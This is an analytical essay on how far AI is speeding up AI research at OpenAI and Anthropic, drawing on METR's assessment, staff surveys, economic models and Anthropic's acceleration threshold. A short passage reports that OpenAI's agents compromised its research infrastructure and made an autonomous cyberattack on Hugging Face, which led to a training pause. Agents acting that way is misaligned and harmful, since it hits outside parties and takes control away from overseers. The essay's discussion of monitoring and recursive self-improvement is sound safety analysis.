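In OpenAI's own data, its agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with calling the system an intern, but someone still has to notice when it needs help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, so the true success rates could be higher or lower.

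In September Anthropic proposed a more ambitious set of measures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development by the first measure.

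The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against treating the chart as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He noted that the share of work at level 5 of automation was still 0%, and that even level 5 seems to mean full autonomy on a single task, which is much less than building a successor. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. As a precedent, he cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release new versions only moderately faster.

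### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same optimisation task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

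Anthropic advises against giving much weight to the 52-times figure, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is incomplete because it includes how long a person needs to reach a 4-times speed-up, but not how much a person could speed up the code in a month. The task also has an unusually good evaluator, as AlphaEvolve's did.

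A second experiment was closer to real research. Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that a method closes:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

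The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week. More importantly, their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys, a common problem with small experiments.

Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so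 the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers faced the two kinds of moment equally often, a model with these scores would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time. It is useful as a second opinion, but a researcher can't tell in advance which kind of moment it is, and would often do worse by following the model every time.

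### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic gets done. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output in a Cobb-Douglas model. This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work.

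Other assumptions about how well code can replace other work, measured by the elasticity σ, lead to almost the same result:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

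The estimate is stable because the amount of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so only a very large coding speed-up could explain eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up could explain the same increase if code can replace other work, because researchers will have moved time towards coding.

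The estimate is much more sensitive to how useful the lines of code are. In a METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and research output rises by a factor of only 2.1. If half of the remaining increase is also nearly useless, the factor falls to 1.5. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, even the full eightfold increase in code would raise research output by a factor of only 1.9.

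Kwa thought the true factor was probably above 2, but some of his colleagues disagreed, and one objected to updating so far on a single metric. The calculation shows that an eightfold increase in code can accompany a fairly modest gain in research, even before accounting for the need for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

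### What staff estimates are worth

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, in informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

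People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR had experienced software developers do real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

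In a February 2026 update, METR judged that AI probably speeds up developers now, but its newer data were very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Its time measurements were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, as many researchers at AI companies now do.

Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When METR surveyed AI users in May 2026, the median answer was that AI had made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A person who uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in one hour saves nine hours only if the job was worth ten hours of work. In a review the same month, METR concluded that an earlier staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

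Self-reports might still help track a trend if a company asked the same people the same question each time. The rise from 4 to 12 at Anthropic doesn't meet that condition, since the polls differed in method and wording. Even accurate answers would describe only how fast individuals work. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips.

### How fast the models improve

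From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure whether all this work produces better models faster, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

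Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The evidence that outsiders can examine comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

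The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models makes this explanation untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

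METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

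Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies to publish above all. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had warned that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR's access was an improvement on that, but the public received something closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement that others can repeat.

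Time horizons, which METR measures, offer some independent support. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic reported in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour and a half in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours a year later. METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. These figures show faster progress, but they don't separate AI's contribution from those of people and chips.

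### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because labour is only one input to progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the researcher speedup in three steps.

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through *compute multipliers*, which are software advances that let the same computing power train a more capable model. If only the software part speeds up, it has to more than double. Where software used to provide half of all progress, it must now move three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.
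2. Finding compute multipliers takes both labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, tripling the rate of discovery with labour alone takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about ten times.

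This means ten times the *speed*, as though each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and squaring is one reason. The table repeats the first two steps for other values in METR's range, with software providing half of earlier progress:

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour needed |
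|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The third step adds even more uncertainty. Suppose software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the progress that a given research effort produces. After four months of progress at twice the normal rate, the labour needed rises from 4 times to about 8, and after four months at three times the normal rate, it rises from 9 times to about 39. The figure of 39 is hard to believe even compared with the staff's own estimate of 12. This suggests that software is progressing at less than three times the normal rate or that something other than labour has helped.

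More experiments may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the equal-weights model, software progress triples if researchers become 3 times as productive and experimental compute also triples. If experimental compute stayed fixed, they would need to be 9 times as productive. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this compute is counted. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that doesn't show how much compute went to experiments.

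AI may also deserve some credit for the extra chips if the company bought them because its AI could use them. But the acceleration would then depend on buying more hardware, and it would slow down if the supply of chips slowed.

The acceleration is also evidence about whether labour can replace experiments. If the two are strong complements, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, no amount of AI labour could triple software progress on a fixed supply of chips. Either labour can replace experiments more easily than that version implies, or experimental compute grew a great deal, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed which.

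Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to the figure of 12 from the staff polls. The agreement adds little support for either number, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence and her estimate could easily have been 3 or 30.

### What holds research back now

Direction-setting, or choosing which research problems and experiments to pursue, is the job that AI has taken over least. Anthropic estimates that it makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If 5% of the work needs a person and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the work as a whole gets done about seven times as fast. Unless people also decide faster, the overall speedup cannot exceed 20 times, however fast the AI is.

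The quality of those decisions may matter more than the time they take. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Suppose a team has 200 ideas, enough chips to test 20, and one idea in 20 works. Choosing at random finds one good idea on average. A researcher whose choices work twice as often finds two, the same gain as doubling the chips. Russell and Wefald studied this problem of choosing which computations to run. Here the computations are training runs, and the choice gets harder as ideas become easier to generate.

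Anthropic answers that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. It also suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. The test of next steps gives this some support, but choosing the next step in an investigation is easier than choosing what to investigate. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up very little of the text that agents write. That measure probably understates the agents' role in planning, because a decision can be written in few words.

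Anthropic says human review is already a bottleneck. People can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so another Claude model now checks every proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If the company merges eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs, and the reviewer catches a third of them, more than five times as many as before still get through. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. The same concern applies to the Claude judges that Anthropic used to score coding sessions and next steps.

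It is harder to tell whether experimental compute is holding research back. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Each of its experimenters ran more experiments in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but its chip supply had also grown a lot. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

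A lack of confidence in monitoring has already stopped some research. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident included what Fortune (2026) describes as an autonomous cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability.

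In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A safety limit on one model therefore hardly reduced total research, though it did slow work on the most capable model, the one that would contribute most to a feedback loop.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

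Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed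 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

The policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate in the past, while METR compared it with the average over a period that included a slow stretch. Anthropic and Cotra could therefore agree about the facts and still disagree about the threshold. Waiting for certainty would also defeat the threshold's purpose, because acceleration in capabilities is a lagging measure. As METR pointed out in July, nobody can observe it until the models exist. The company can at least act sooner if expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold.

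### Acceleration or recursion?

Claude helps build the models that replace it, and AI is probably one of the main reasons those models now improve faster. This is a feedback loop of the kind Yudkowsky described, but people are part of it, so it isn't the fully autonomous process that Anthropic means by RSI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

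The published data don't show whether the loop can sustain itself. If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays there, the gains from AI may be feeding back more and more weakly. If it doubles again with the same chips and staff, the gains are compounding. The data contain roughly one change of pace, which fits both patterns. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, so the figures can't show self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it, which needs no growth in outside inputs.

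Cotra's third step is an argument for compounding. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI must help more each month just to hold a doubled pace. She adds that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up brings the next one sooner, would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires AI's contribution to keep growing faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and the evidence for this is either indirect or redacted.

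Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because judgment doesn't improve with scale or because chips and energy run short. In the second, AI automates most of the work and efficiency gains compound, but people still set directions and judge results. In the third, full RSI, AI systems build their own successors at a pace that depends on computing power and how quickly they find better algorithms. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is probably heading for the second future. The published figures fit that future best, but they would look much the same in the early stages of full RSI, and a stall could still follow a year of rapid progress.

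A company could learn more by running the experiment that Yudkowsky could only imagine for Intel's engineers. It could give randomly chosen research teams last year's model for a month, keep everyone's computing power the same, and have judges compare the results without knowing which teams had which model. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the newer model's advantage was growing. The company would lose some of those teams' output for a month but would gain evidence about its own acceleration that doesn't rely on benchmarks or on people's impressions of their own speed.
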